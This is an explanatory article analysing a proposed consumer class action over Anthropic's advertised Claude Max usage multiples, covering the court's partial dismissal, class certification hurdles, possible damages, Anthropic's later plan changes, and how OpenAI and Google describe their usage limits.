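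The Ninth Circuit applied this rule to California's consumer laws in *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020). Kathleen Sonner had bought Joint Juice, a supplement drink that its maker advertised as good for the joints. Shortly before trial, she dropped her claim for damages and asked only for restitution, so that a judge would decide the case instead of a jury. She wanted $32 million for a class of buyers, the same amount she had sought as damages. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case because she hadn't shown that damages would be inadequate.

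California state courts don't apply this rule to UCL and FAL claims, so a customer can have a valid claim under state law that a federal judge won't hear.

Kahn's original complaint looks vulnerable to the rule. The complaint says that he "has no adequate remedy at law" but doesn't explain why. It also seeks damages on other claims, alleging that he overpaid for the same two plans. If a jury can award him that money as damages, he has no obvious need for a judge to award it as restitution.

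He might reply that his other claims could fail and leave him with nothing. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Guzman v. Polaris* (2022). One buyer of an off-road vehicle had waited too long to sue for damages under the CLRA but still had time to sue under the UCL. The court held that the CLRA claim had been an adequate remedy even though the buyer could no longer use it. It required the UCL claim to be dismissed too, but allowed the buyer to refile it in state court.

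The request for an injunction is different, because damages for past purchases don't stop misleading advertising in the future. But a customer seeking an injunction in federal court must face some risk of future harm, and Kahn now knows what the multiples mean. The Ninth Circuit allowed a customer in that position to seek an injunction in *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018), which concerned wipes labeled "flushable". It reasoned that a customer who has been misled once may be unable to trust the label when deciding whether to buy again. Anthropic could answer that it has since replaced Max 20x and now states the weekly multiples.

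This rule would explain why Tse dismissed the two claims that can't lead to damages and kept three that can. But other defects could also explain the dismissals, such as too little detail about an unfair practice. If the remedy was the problem, the plaintiffs could try to explain what restitution would give them that damages wouldn't, or ask only for an injunction.

The dismissal matters most for Kahn because the UCL and FAL don't require personal use, so they could have given him a claim under a consumer statute even if he had bought Max for business.

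### Lower limits in the middle of a paid month

The plaintiffs also say that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening usage limits during billing periods. This accusation, which wasn't in Kahn's original complaint, concerns a different kind of harm from the claim about the advertised multiples, because a customer who understood the limits perfectly could still object if Anthropic lowered them after taking payment.

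Kahn was on Max 5x when Anthropic reduced peak-hour session allowances on March 26, 2026. If Anthropic charged him on the fifth of each month, it made the change three weeks into a month he had already paid for. His weekly limit stayed the same.

Constantin reports that Tse rejected this complaint but doesn't say which law it came under. It could fall under the UCL, which bans unfair practices, or the claim for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. Radar Digital lists three surviving claims and reports that the others failed at this stage. The implied covenant claim isn't on the list, so Tse apparently dismissed it too.

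The covenant matters most when a contract lets one side make decisions that affect the other. A company that can set usage limits at its discretion must do so in good faith. Subscribers would have to show that Anthropic used its discretion to take away something they had paid for.

The California Supreme Court held in *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development* (1992) that doing what a contract expressly permits doesn't breach the implied covenant. A commercial lease allowed the landlord to end the lease if the tenant asked to sublet the space, and then to rent it to the new tenant directly and keep any profit. The landlord did so, the tenant sued, and the court ruled for the landlord.

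Anthropic's argument about the rules for adjusting limits fits this case well. If customers agreed that the company could change their plans at its discretion, the contract allowed it to reduce peak-hour usage. The company also had a plausible reason, since it was short of computing capacity at those hours. California courts also often dismiss implied covenant claims that merely repeat a breach of contract claim and ask for the same money.

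Neither news report gives Tse's reasoning on this point, so it isn't clear how far his ruling goes. Anthropic probably couldn't do whatever it liked after taking payment. If the footnote let it charge a customer $200 for Max 20x and reduce the plan to Pro's limits the next day, Anthropic would have promised almost nothing in return for the money, and courts try not to read contracts that way. A temporary reduction at busy times, with no change to the weekly total, is much easier to defend.

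To revive the complaint, the plaintiffs would probably need to identify a particular reduction, show that it fell within a month that Kahn or Smith had paid for, and say how much usage they lost. They would also need to explain why Anthropic's terms didn't permit the reduction.

### The outcomes and the next filings

The table shows the status of the claims after the ruling. The repairs it lists for the FAL, UCL and implied covenant claims are those that would be needed to address common objections to such claims.

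| Claim | Outcome on November 6 | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| CLRA (Smith) | Continues | None needed |
| CLRA (Kahn) | Dismissed | Add facts showing personal use |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Continues | None needed |
| Breach of contract | Continues | None needed |
| FAL | Dismissed | Explain why damages would be inadequate |
| UCL | Dismissed | Explain why damages would be inadequate, and give details of any unfair practice |
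| Implied covenant | Apparently dismissed | Identify a reduction that the terms didn't permit |

The plaintiffs had until December 2, 2026 to file an amended complaint, according to Radar Digital. If they filed one, Anthropic can ask Tse to dismiss the rewritten claims, which would lead to another round of arguments before the case moves on. Otherwise, Anthropic must answer the existing complaint by December 16.

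In its answer to a complaint, a defendant has to admit or deny each allegation, or state that it doesn't know enough to do either. Anthropic can't plausibly claim not to know its own weekly limits, so it will have to admit or deny the plaintiffs' figures of 3.5 and 6 times Pro's usage, although it can deny them without giving the correct ones.

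## What would it take for other subscribers to be paid?

Other Max subscribers will receive money only if Anthropic settles the case, or if a judge certifies a class and the plaintiffs then win. The amount would depend on how the court measures their loss. Someone who paid $2,400 for a year of Max 20x could be owed anywhere from nothing to the full $2,400.

Nobody can file a claim yet. *Anthropic Claude Max Usage Class Action Lawsuit 2026* (Levine, 2026) reported in July that there was nothing to claim, and Magistrate Judge Alex Tse's November ruling didn't change that.

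### Who is in the proposed class?

Kahn's original complaint limits the class to people in the United States who bought or upgraded to either Max plan on Claude.com or in the desktop app since April 9, 2025. That seems to leave out anyone who subscribed through a phone's app store. The class covers only "natural persons", so it excludes companies that bought plans for their staff. It also excludes the court's staff and Anthropic's officers and directors, along with their families.

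This class definition includes people who never had a weekly limit, such as someone who bought Max in April and canceled in July, before the limits began on August 28, 2025. It also includes people who bought Max for work, whom the Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA) doesn't protect. The plaintiffs could fix both problems by starting the class period in late August and proposing a subclass, or smaller group, for the CLRA claim.

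Tse's order, published by Justia, refers only to a "putative class of Claude Max subscribers" ("putative" means proposed). It doesn't show whether the consolidated complaint changed the dates or the exclusions.

Kahn's lawyers estimated in June that the class had thousands of members, about 18% of them in California. 凤凰网 also wrote of thousands in November. The true number is probably much higher. Coverage of Anthropic's securities filing gives revenue but no count of Max subscribers. About 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by the token. The remaining $3.3 billion or so came from everything else, including subscriptions. If a tenth of that came from Max subscribers in the United States paying an average of $150 a month, there were about 360,000 of them. The tenth is a guess, but 5,000 subscribers would have paid only $4.5 million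 in those six months, or about 0.14% of the $3.3 billion.

The lawyers had little reason to give a higher estimate, since claims of $2,400 each from about 2,100 people would exceed the $5 million threshold for federal court.

### Why the case is in open court

Many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. The same terms usually ban class actions, and the US Supreme Court upheld such a ban in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Each customer then has to bring a separate claim, and most people won't do that for a few hundred dollars.

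Anthropic's consumer terms, which choose California law, instead send disputes to the San Francisco courts, so Kahn could file a proposed class action there.

In 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI asked the same federal court to send a subscriber's lawsuit to arbitration. Devin Rose had paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, the paid version of xAI's chatbot, and says the company charged him for three more months through automatic renewal. He sued for himself and other subscribers. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026), xAI argued that Rose had agreed to arbitration when he created a free account.

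Judge Noël Wise rejected that argument on October 22. The link to xAI's terms was at the bottom of the sign-up screen, well below the buttons. Once Rose had clicked "Sign up with email", he had no reason to read on, and the page didn't make him acknowledge the terms. Wise adopted another judge's reasoning about an identical screen. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* describes that case, in which xAI had tried to enforce a clause about where customers could sue.

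The Ninth Circuit has also become stricter about online terms. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* describes a ruling against the website JustAnswer, in which the court criticized the notice's small font, its position and its unclear connection to the button customers clicked.

Unlike xAI's sign-up page, Anthropic's required customers to tick a box to accept the terms. If those terms had included an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions, Anthropic could probably have kept Kahn's case out of court.

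The box also helps the plaintiffs by making it hard for Anthropic to deny that customers everywhere agreed to California law. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit threw out a nationwide class of car buyers suing under California's consumer laws, because other states' laws differed and those states had an interest in applying their own. If Tse followed *Mazza*, the consumer claim might cover only the roughly 18% of subscribers who live in California.

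Kahn's lawyers can answer that Anthropic wrote the clause choosing California law, and that the same clause makes customers "waive any claims that may arise under the laws of other jurisdictions." It would be odd if a subscriber in Ohio had given up Ohio's consumer law and couldn't use California's either. Anthropic could still argue that the clause covers only disputes about the terms, not disputes about advertising.

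### What a judge must find to certify a class

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions. For a class seeking money, the plaintiffs must show that:

1. the class has too many members for each to join the lawsuit individually;
2. the members share at least one important question, with the same answer for all of them;
3. the named plaintiffs' claims are typical of the other members' claims;
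4. the named plaintiffs and their lawyers will protect the other members' interests;
5. the shared questions matter more than the individual ones, and a class action is a better way to decide them than separate lawsuits.

The plaintiffs need evidence at this stage, because a judge can no longer assume that the complaint is true, as Tse did in November. Anthropic can offer its own evidence.

The first two conditions should be easy to meet. Even a few thousand people are too many to join the suit individually, and all the buyers' claims involve the same question of what "5x or 20x more usage than Pro" promised. Anthropic has the billing records to identify the buyers. The main dispute will probably be over the fifth condition, which lawyers call predominance.

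### Does the uniform wording outweigh the differences between buyers?

The plaintiffs' biggest advantage is that Anthropic showed the usage multiples on the screens where people paid. In *Stearns v. Ticketmaster* (2011), the Ninth Circuit said that when a company makes the same important misstatement to everyone in a class, a court can infer that they all relied on it. It declined to infer this in *Mazza* because many of the car buyers had probably never seen Honda's advertisements. Max customers almost certainly saw the multiples, which were how they told the two plans apart.

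The plaintiffs will still have to prove that the wording stayed the same. Anthropic's launch announcement of April 2025 and its pricing page of May 2026 both use it, but they are more than a year apart. Such evidence fell short in *Rushing v. Williams Sonoma Inc* (2025), where the retailer wanted the court to change a class definition because of its online terms. It relied on "a few screenshots" and vague statements about pages that went back to 2016, and the judge refused because it hadn't shown what customers would have seen. Kahn's lawyers can avoid this problem by getting the old versions of the sales pages from Anthropic.

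Anthropic can point out that buyers knew different things. Some had received the July 2025 email about weekly limits, some had read the help page about sessions, and some had used Max 5x for months. These differences matter most for negligent misrepresentation, because each buyer must have reasonably relied on the false statement. They matter less under the CLRA, where the test is how a reasonable customer would understand the advertising.

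Differences in what subscribers understood should matter least for the breach of contract claim, because courts generally read a standard contract the same way for everyone who accepted it. That claim also applies to people who used Claude for work. If the usage multiples were part of the contract, it is probably the easiest claim to certify as a class action.

The CLRA claim is harder because it covers only personal use. Max is mainly for heavy users, many of them programmers, so a large share may have bought it for their jobs. Anthropic's billing records probably don't show why someone subscribed. The court could ask people to state their purpose under oath on a claim form, but Anthropic would want the right to challenge their answers, which could lead to thousands of small disputes of the kind Rule 23 is meant to avoid.

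The plaintiffs may also lack the right person to bring the CLRA claim for Max 20x buyers. Tse dismissed Kahn's claim because Kahn gave too little detail about personal use. That leaves Solomon Smith, whom the order describes as upgrading to Max 5x. Anthropic could argue that Smith's claim isn't typical, since a Max 5x buyer relied on a different number and didn't buy the plan labeled "Save 50%". One analysis from January 2026 also found that Max 5x gave more than five times Pro's weekly usage. If that's right, Smith could lose even if Max 20x fell far short. The plaintiffs could solve this by reviving Kahn's claim or adding someone who bought Max 20x for personal use.

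### What about subscribers who never reached a weekly limit?

Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that the weekly limits would affect fewer than 5% of Pro and Max subscribers. Even if the share was several times higher among Max subscribers, most of the class may never have reached the limits. Anthropic can argue that those subscribers lost nothing, because they could use Claude as much as they wanted.

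The plaintiffs argue that everyone overpaid when they bought the plan. A driver who buys an electric car with half the advertised range has overpaid, even if they never drive far enough to run out. This argument is good if the higher allowance affected the price, and it lets the plaintiffs avoid examining each person's use.

Who can collect also depends on what counts as the injury. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that every class member must have suffered a real injury to recover damages in federal court. If overpaying is the injury, everyone who paid the inflated price qualifies, but if the injury is running out of usage, the class could shrink to the people who reached the weekly limit. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Olean v. Bumble Bee* (2022), a judge may certify a class that includes some uninjured people, but a large number of them would make it harder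 to avoid individual questions about who was injured.

### How much could a subscriber recover?

As an illustration rather than a prediction, suppose a subscriber paid $200 a month for a year of Max 20x, or $2,400 in total, and the weekly limit applied throughout. The table shows the subscriber's loss if Max 20x allowed 6 times Pro's weekly usage, as Kahn's lawyers calculate, or 14 times, as measurements from early 2026 imply.

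| Measure of loss | Max 20x gave 6 times Pro's weekly usage | Max 20x gave 14 times |
|---|---|---|
| Full refund | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Proportional shortfall | $1,680 | $720 |
| Amount paid above Pro's price per unit | $960 | $0 |
| Price premium, using an invented survey result | $600 | Probably less |
| Usage credits | Whatever the subscriber spent because of the shortfall | Probably less |

Kahn says in his original complaint that CLRA damages include "all amounts paid" for the Max plans, which would mean a full refund. Elsewhere in the complaint, he says only that he overpaid. A full refund is unlikely, because subscribers got a year of Claude for their money. A California appeals court refused to order refunds for buyers of "light" cigarettes in *In re Tobacco Cases II* (2015) because the buyers hadn't shown that the cigarettes were worth less than what they paid.

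The proportional measure is the simplest. A subscriber who expected 20 units of usage and got 6 received 70% less than expected, and 70% of $2,400 is $1,680. The result depends on when the subscriber joined. If the subscriber's year began on April 9, 2025, the weekly limit applied for only about 61% of it, which reduces the loss to about $1,030.

Anthropic would object that this method treats every unit as equally valuable. Most people value the first hours of Claude in a week more than the last, and some paid for larger sessions rather than a larger weekly total. Using the price per unit on other plans gives a more cautious figure. Pro costs $20 for one unit, so six units would cost $120 a month, and the subscriber overpaid by $80. But if Max 20x gave at least ten times Pro's weekly usage, it cost no more per unit than Pro, and the subscriber lost nothing by this measure.

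Damages could be higher under contract law, because they are meant to give people the value of what they were promised. At Pro's price, 20 units are worth $400 a month and 6 are worth $120. The difference is $3,360 over a year, more than the subscriber paid. But most subscribers would never have used all 20 units, and in the complaint Kahn seeks only the overpayment on the contract claim.

### Estimating the price premium with a survey

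Buyers often sue over a price premium, the extra amount they paid because of a misleading claim. In a case over Hershey's advertising, for example, a plaintiff said she had paid more for the products than she otherwise would have (*Order Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

Economists usually estimate the premium with a conjoint survey, which asks people to choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and features. In this case, respondents might choose between AI plans with different session limits, weekly limits and prices. From thousands of choices, a statistician can estimate how much less people would pay for a plan described as giving "20 times per session and 6 times per week". If they would pay $150 a month instead of $200, the premium would be $50 a month, or $600 over the year.

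This measure suits a class action because one survey can cover everyone who bought the same plan, whether or not they reached a limit. In *Lytle v. Nutramax* (2024), a case about joint supplements for dogs, the Ninth Circuit allowed certification based on a survey that the plaintiffs' expert had designed but not yet run. But the Supreme Court held in *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013) that a damages model must match the plaintiffs' theory of what the company did wrong. A survey about the value of Claude in general would fail, because the plaintiffs complain only about the multiples and the savings claim.

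Anthropic can also argue that what people say they would pay isn't the market price. Radar Digital reports that the plan that replaced Max 20x still costs $200, although Anthropic now advertises it as ten times Pro's weekly usage. If customers keep paying $200 when the advertised multiple is ten, perhaps the old wording didn't raise the price. The comparison is imperfect because ten is more than the six that the plaintiffs allege, and the new plan drops the five-hour limit for verified accounts.

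Usage credits are easier to count but harder to connect to the advertising. Credits that a subscriber bought after reaching the weekly limit could count as a loss if the promised allowance would have covered the same work. Credits bought because a session's allowance had run out would not, since the plaintiffs largely accept that the session allowances were as advertised. The court could use Anthropic's records to distinguish the two, but the loss would differ for each subscriber. It would also have to avoid compensating people twice for the same missing usage.

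### What an injunction could change

The order Kahn wants against the advertising could require Anthropic to state the weekly multiple next to the price and to drop "Save 50%" unless the saving holds over a week. It wouldn't necessarily give anyone more usage, because Anthropic could comply by rewording the ads without changing the limits.

With the False Advertising Law and Unfair Competition Law claims dismissed for now, Smith's CLRA claim is the main route to an injunction. Anthropic's current sales pages already state weekly multiples, so a judge may see little need for one. A judge can also reject an injunction but let claims for damages proceed. In a case about how well Beats headphones work with Android phones, a federal judge in San Francisco let a customer pursue her main claims but denied her claim for an injunction, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Largely Denies Motion To Dismiss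 Beats Headphones False Advertising Suit* (2026).

### The stages before any payment

Both sides must next exchange documents and question witnesses, a process called discovery. The plaintiffs can then ask for certification. In *Roiz et al. v. California Physicians Service et al* (2026), another proposed class action in the same court, Judge William Orrick heard a motion to dismiss in August 2026 and set a deadline of December 16, 2027 for the certification motion. If the gap in Kahn is also about sixteen months, the certification motion would be due in early 2028.

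The side that loses on certification can ask the Ninth Circuit to hear an immediate appeal. If the class remains certified, its members receive a notice and can leave the class to keep their right to sue separately. Those who do nothing are bound by the result, even if Anthropic wins. Anthropic can then ask for judgment without a trial. If that fails, a jury decides whether the company is liable and, if so, how much it owes. Another appeal could delay payment further.

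A settlement would be faster, though a judge would have to approve it as fair. Anthropic's settlement with authors whose books it had pirated won final approval almost two years after they sued. They filed the suit in August 2024, a judge certified a class in July 2025, and the two sides reached a deal the following month. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the court held its hearing on final approval in May 2026. It approved the deal in July.

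Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors is a poor guide to what Max subscribers might get. Copyright law allows large fixed awards for each work, which put Anthropic under great pressure to settle, while Kahn's claims depend on proving what subscribers lost. Lawyers' fees also come out of many settlements. In the authors' case, the fees were about $101.5 million, or 7% of the fund, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The share is often much higher in smaller cases.

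AT&T's $60 million settlement over slowed "unlimited" data is a closer comparison. It works out to at most $17 for each of the 3.5 million or more affected customers.

If no judge certifies a class and Anthropic doesn't agree to a class settlement, Kahn and Smith can continue only for themselves. Other subscribers could still sue individually. San Francisco's small claims court hears claims by individuals for up to $12,500, enough to cover several years of Max 20x fees, but each subscriber would have to prove what Anthropic advertised and how much the shortfall cost them.

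## What has Anthropic changed since, and how do rivals describe their limits?

Anthropic now states which period its usage multiples cover. Since October 30, 2026, it has sold its $100 plan as five times Pro's usage per session and per week, and its $200 plan, formerly Max 20x, as ten times Pro's weekly usage. The weekly limits on the two plans didn't change that day, so by Anthropic's figures, Max 20x was probably giving ten times Pro's weekly usage in late October, half of what Kahn says its advertising promised. The figures don't show what the plan gave in 2025, or in April 2026 when Kahn bought it.

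### The missing words "per session"

The sales page that Kahn complains about gave no period for "5x or 20x more usage", but an earlier version of Anthropic's pricing page, apparently from mid-2025, offered "5x or 20x more usage per session than Pro". A note below the plans read "additional usage limits apply".

In a later copy of Anthropic's page, the same line reads "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro". That copy also lists Claude Cowork and a PowerPoint add-in, which Anthropic launched in early 2026, so the company seems to have removed "per session" between mid-2025 and early 2026. The weekly limits began in the same period, on August 28, 2025. Anthropic's reason for removing the words isn't publicly known, and the company may only have wanted a shorter line.

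The older wording helps the plaintiffs because it shows that the sales page had room for the clearer phrase, which Anthropic had already written. They will want to know who removed it and whether that person knew about the weekly limits. But the older wording also supports Anthropic's claim that it meant sessions all along. Kahn subscribed to Pro in June 2025, so he may have seen "per session" then, although it wasn't on the screens from which he says he bought Max.

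The change also complicates the proposed class, which goes back to April 2025. The plaintiffs' best argument for a class action is that everyone saw the same words, but people who bought Max while the page said "per session" read a different promise from those who bought it later. The plaintiffs could address this by starting the class period on the day the phrase disappeared.

After Kahn sued, the pricing page mentioned the five-hour session in at least one place. A guide from around August 2026 by Verdent, which sells a coding tool, cites the page for the claim that Pro gives at least five times more usage "per five-hour session" than the free plan. A careful reader might have guessed that the Max multiples also applied per session, but still wouldn't have learned how much more Max gave over a week.

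### The plans since October 30

Anthropic renamed Max 5x as Max and Max 20x as Ultra. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported on the day that prices and weekly allowances stayed the same on both plans. (Radar Digital dates the change to November.) The pricing page now has a table with a separate row for each limit. As of November 25, Anthropic listed these terms, shown here with the monthly prices:

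| | Pro | Max | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $20, or $17 if paid yearly | $100 | $200 |
| Session limit | 1x | 5x | None for verified accounts |
| Weekly limit | 1x | 5x | 10x |
| Use of Fable | Only with usage credits | Up to 50% of the weekly limit | Up to 50% of the weekly limit |
| Monthly credit for the developer API | None | $100 | $200 |

On its help page *What is the Max plan?*, Anthropic promises subscribers to the $100 plan five times Pro's usage "every five hours and every week", which matches the table. It also says each account's weekly limit resets at a fixed day and time, regardless of when the subscription began.

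Anthropic is removing the session limit for Ultra subscribers. Developers on the $200 plan had often reached it while writing or debugging code and had to stop, according to *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 智东西. The limit ended immediately for most existing subscribers to the $200 plan, while newer accounts keep a temporary limit until Anthropic has verified them. Pro and Max subscribers still have the session limit.

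Anthropic verifies accounts automatically, based on the account, its payment history and other factors, according to the Ultra help page as reported in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026). Confirming a phone number at checkout is a separate step and doesn't lift the limit by itself. Subscribers can check their status in the usage settings, where the bar for the current session disappears once the account is verified. Anthropic hasn't said how many days verification takes.

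A verified subscriber can now use up a week's allowance much faster. Kahn observed one full session using 15% of the weekly allowance. At that rate, the five-hour session limit made the allowance last at least 30 hours. Without that limit, someone running many agents at once could use up the week's allowance in a day and then have to wait or buy usage credits. Usage is still not unlimited, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026) cautioned.

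Fable, the most capable model that Anthropic offers subscribers, has its own weekly cap. Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half their weekly limit on it, which is 2.5 times Pro's whole weekly allowance on Max and five times on Ultra. Pro includes no Fable use, so the multiples of 5 and 10 don't apply to Fable use.

### Did Anthropic say why?

Anthropic says it verifies accounts to prevent fraud and abuse, according to 林. None of the coverage quotes a reason for the new names or for dropping the session limit.

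智东西 saw the change as a move to win and keep customers. OpenAI had announced a day earlier that it was doubling usage on several plans, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic interpreted "20x" as a multiple of the session allowance, so the old name also no longer made sense for a plan with no session limit.

Anthropic made the change four and a half months after Kahn sued and a week before Magistrate Judge Alex Tse's ruling. The timing doesn't establish that the lawsuit contributed to the change.

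Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits how the plaintiffs can use the change in court. They cannot use a later precaution to prove that a defendant was negligent or otherwise at fault, and in *Pastor v. State Farm* (2007) the federal appeals court in Chicago applied the rule to an insurer that had clarified the wording of its policy. The plaintiffs could still use the new wording for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that a clearer description was feasible, if Anthropic disputes that.

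The rule doesn't bar the use of the mid-2025 page, because Anthropic published it before Kahn bought Max. It also doesn't protect Anthropic's records of what the weekly limits were.

### What do the new multiples imply about price?

Max and Ultra offer no bulk discount on weekly usage. Max costs $100 a month for five times Pro's weekly usage and Ultra costs $200 for ten times, so both cost $20 for each multiple of Pro's usage. Pro costs the same $20 when paid monthly, but $17 a month when paid yearly, an option Anthropic doesn't offer on the other two plans.

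For the second $100, Ultra subscribers get double the weekly allowance and no session limit. Max and Ultra also include API credits, which Pro doesn't. The credits save money for developers who would otherwise pay for the same usage, but they equal the subscription price on both plans, so they give Ultra no advantage over Max per dollar. Someone who uses only Fable pays $40 per unit on either plan, because the cap stops them halfway through the weekly allowance.

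These prices are also relevant to the old "Save 50%" label. If weekly limits did not change on October 30, a customer who bought Max 20x on October 29 saved nothing per unit of weekly usage compared with Max 5x.

### Do they show what Max 20x delivered earlier?

They are good evidence for late October 2026. The reports that weekly allowances didn't change cover only Max and Ultra, so the inference also requires that Pro's allowance stayed the same, and nothing suggests that it changed. The most likely multiples for that period are therefore 5 for Max 5x and 10 for Max 20x.

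This is a mixed result for the plaintiffs. A Max 20x customer who expected twenty times Pro's weekly usage got half of that. The loss is $100 a month if calculated in proportion to the shortfall, but zero if the usage is valued at Pro's price per unit. Max 5x gave exactly what the plaintiffs say Anthropic advertised, so any claim about that plan would have to rest on earlier months.

The multiples can't be assumed to apply to 2025, because Anthropic has changed its limits and models since then. The Max plans' Sonnet 4 hours in its July 2025 emails work out to only 3.5 and 6 times Pro's. Either Anthropic later raised the Max plans' weekly limits relative to Pro's, or the hours were never an accurate measure of the limits.

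It is harder to tell whether the current multiples applied in early 2026. Dobrushskiy's usage log from February and March put the weekly allowance on Max 20x at about 2.2 times that on Max 5x, close to the present ratio of two. If Max 5x already gave five times Pro's weekly usage, Max 20x would have given about eleven times. The current multiples could therefore have been in place, or nearly so, before Kahn's upgrade in April. However, the researcher who worked out the limits from Anthropic's server data in January found that Max 5x gave eight times Pro's weekly usage. If that is right, Anthropic changed the weekly limit on Pro, Max 5x or both between January and October.

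A Pro subscriber's usage log from April could help show how Kahn's weekly limit compared with Pro's when he bought Max 20x. Kahn reports that a full session used 15% of his weekly limit. If a full Pro session used 7.5% of Pro's weekly limit, and a Max 20x session allowed 20 times as much usage as a Pro session, his plan already gave him ten times Pro's weekly usage.

### How OpenAI and Google describe their limits

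OpenAI and Google also sell subscriptions for $100 or more a month, and they must also describe an amount of computing that varies with each request. By the end of October 2026, OpenAI had three versions of its Pro plan, which 智东西 lists as Pro 100, 200 and 500. It had just doubled the usage on all three for ChatGPT Work and its coding agent, Codex. As reported, the doubling has no stated period, and neither does "20x more usage". The period matters because a company can double one limit without doubling another, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it raised Claude Code's session limit but didn't double the weekly one.

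OpenAI's technical documentation for Codex has been more specific. In autumn 2025 it estimated 30–150 messages every five hours on the $20 Plus plan and 300–1,500 on the $200 Pro plan. It also mentioned a weekly limit but didn't give its size. A buyer could see that Pro gave ten times as many messages every five hours for ten times the price, but couldn't tell whether its weekly limit was also ten times as high.

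Google used a simpler unit for its Gemini chat app, prompts per day. In September 2025 its help pages listed a limit of 100 prompts a day to its best general model on the $20 AI Pro plan and 500 on the $250 AI Ultra plan. If that is the only limit, a plan with five times as many prompts a day also gives five times as many over a month. The prices aren't directly comparable, because Ultra also included video generation and other services.

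Subscribers complained on Google's developer forum about limits in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, which also offers Anthropic's Claude models. According to the first post in the thread, *[Ultra] Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, Google's description of the Ultra plan promised a quota that refreshed every five hours and "No weekly rate limit", but the Claude models were showing a wait of more than two days. The poster wasn't sure whether the wait was deliberate or a bug. Another user reported that Google had changed the description to "Highest weekly rate limits". These are customers' accounts, not Google's terms.

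| Service | Date | Period named | Amount in countable units | Where the company stated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Max and Ultra | November 2026 | Five hours (Max only) and a week | No, multiples of Pro | Pricing page and help pages |
| Codex on OpenAI's $200 plan | Autumn 2025 | Five hours, plus a weekly limit of unstated size | Yes, a range of messages | Technical documentation |
| Gemini app on Google AI Ultra | September 2025 | A day | Yes, prompts | Help pages |
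| Antigravity on Google's Ultra plan | Not given | Five hours, later a week | No | Plan description |

The OpenAI and Gemini figures are about a year old, and OpenAI has added plans since. They still show that a company selling this kind of service can state a numerical limit and the period it covers, and the plaintiffs could cite them for that. Anthropic could reply that heavy users of coding agents already knew to expect both a short-term and a weekly limit, since its competitors had both.

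Limits given in countable units can still be imprecise. The top of OpenAI's range for Pro is five times the bottom, because one message can be a quick question and another can start a long programming job. A multiple avoids that problem for a customer comparing two plans, provided the company names the period, but the customer still can't tell from it how much work either plan will do.

The weakness in Anthropic's new wording is that every multiple depends on Pro, which has no fixed quantity. In *What is the Pro plan?*, Anthropic reserves the right to add weekly or monthly caps, or limits on particular models and features, at its discretion. The help page for Max contains the same reservation. Anthropic could therefore cut usage on all three plans and still keep its advertised multiples.
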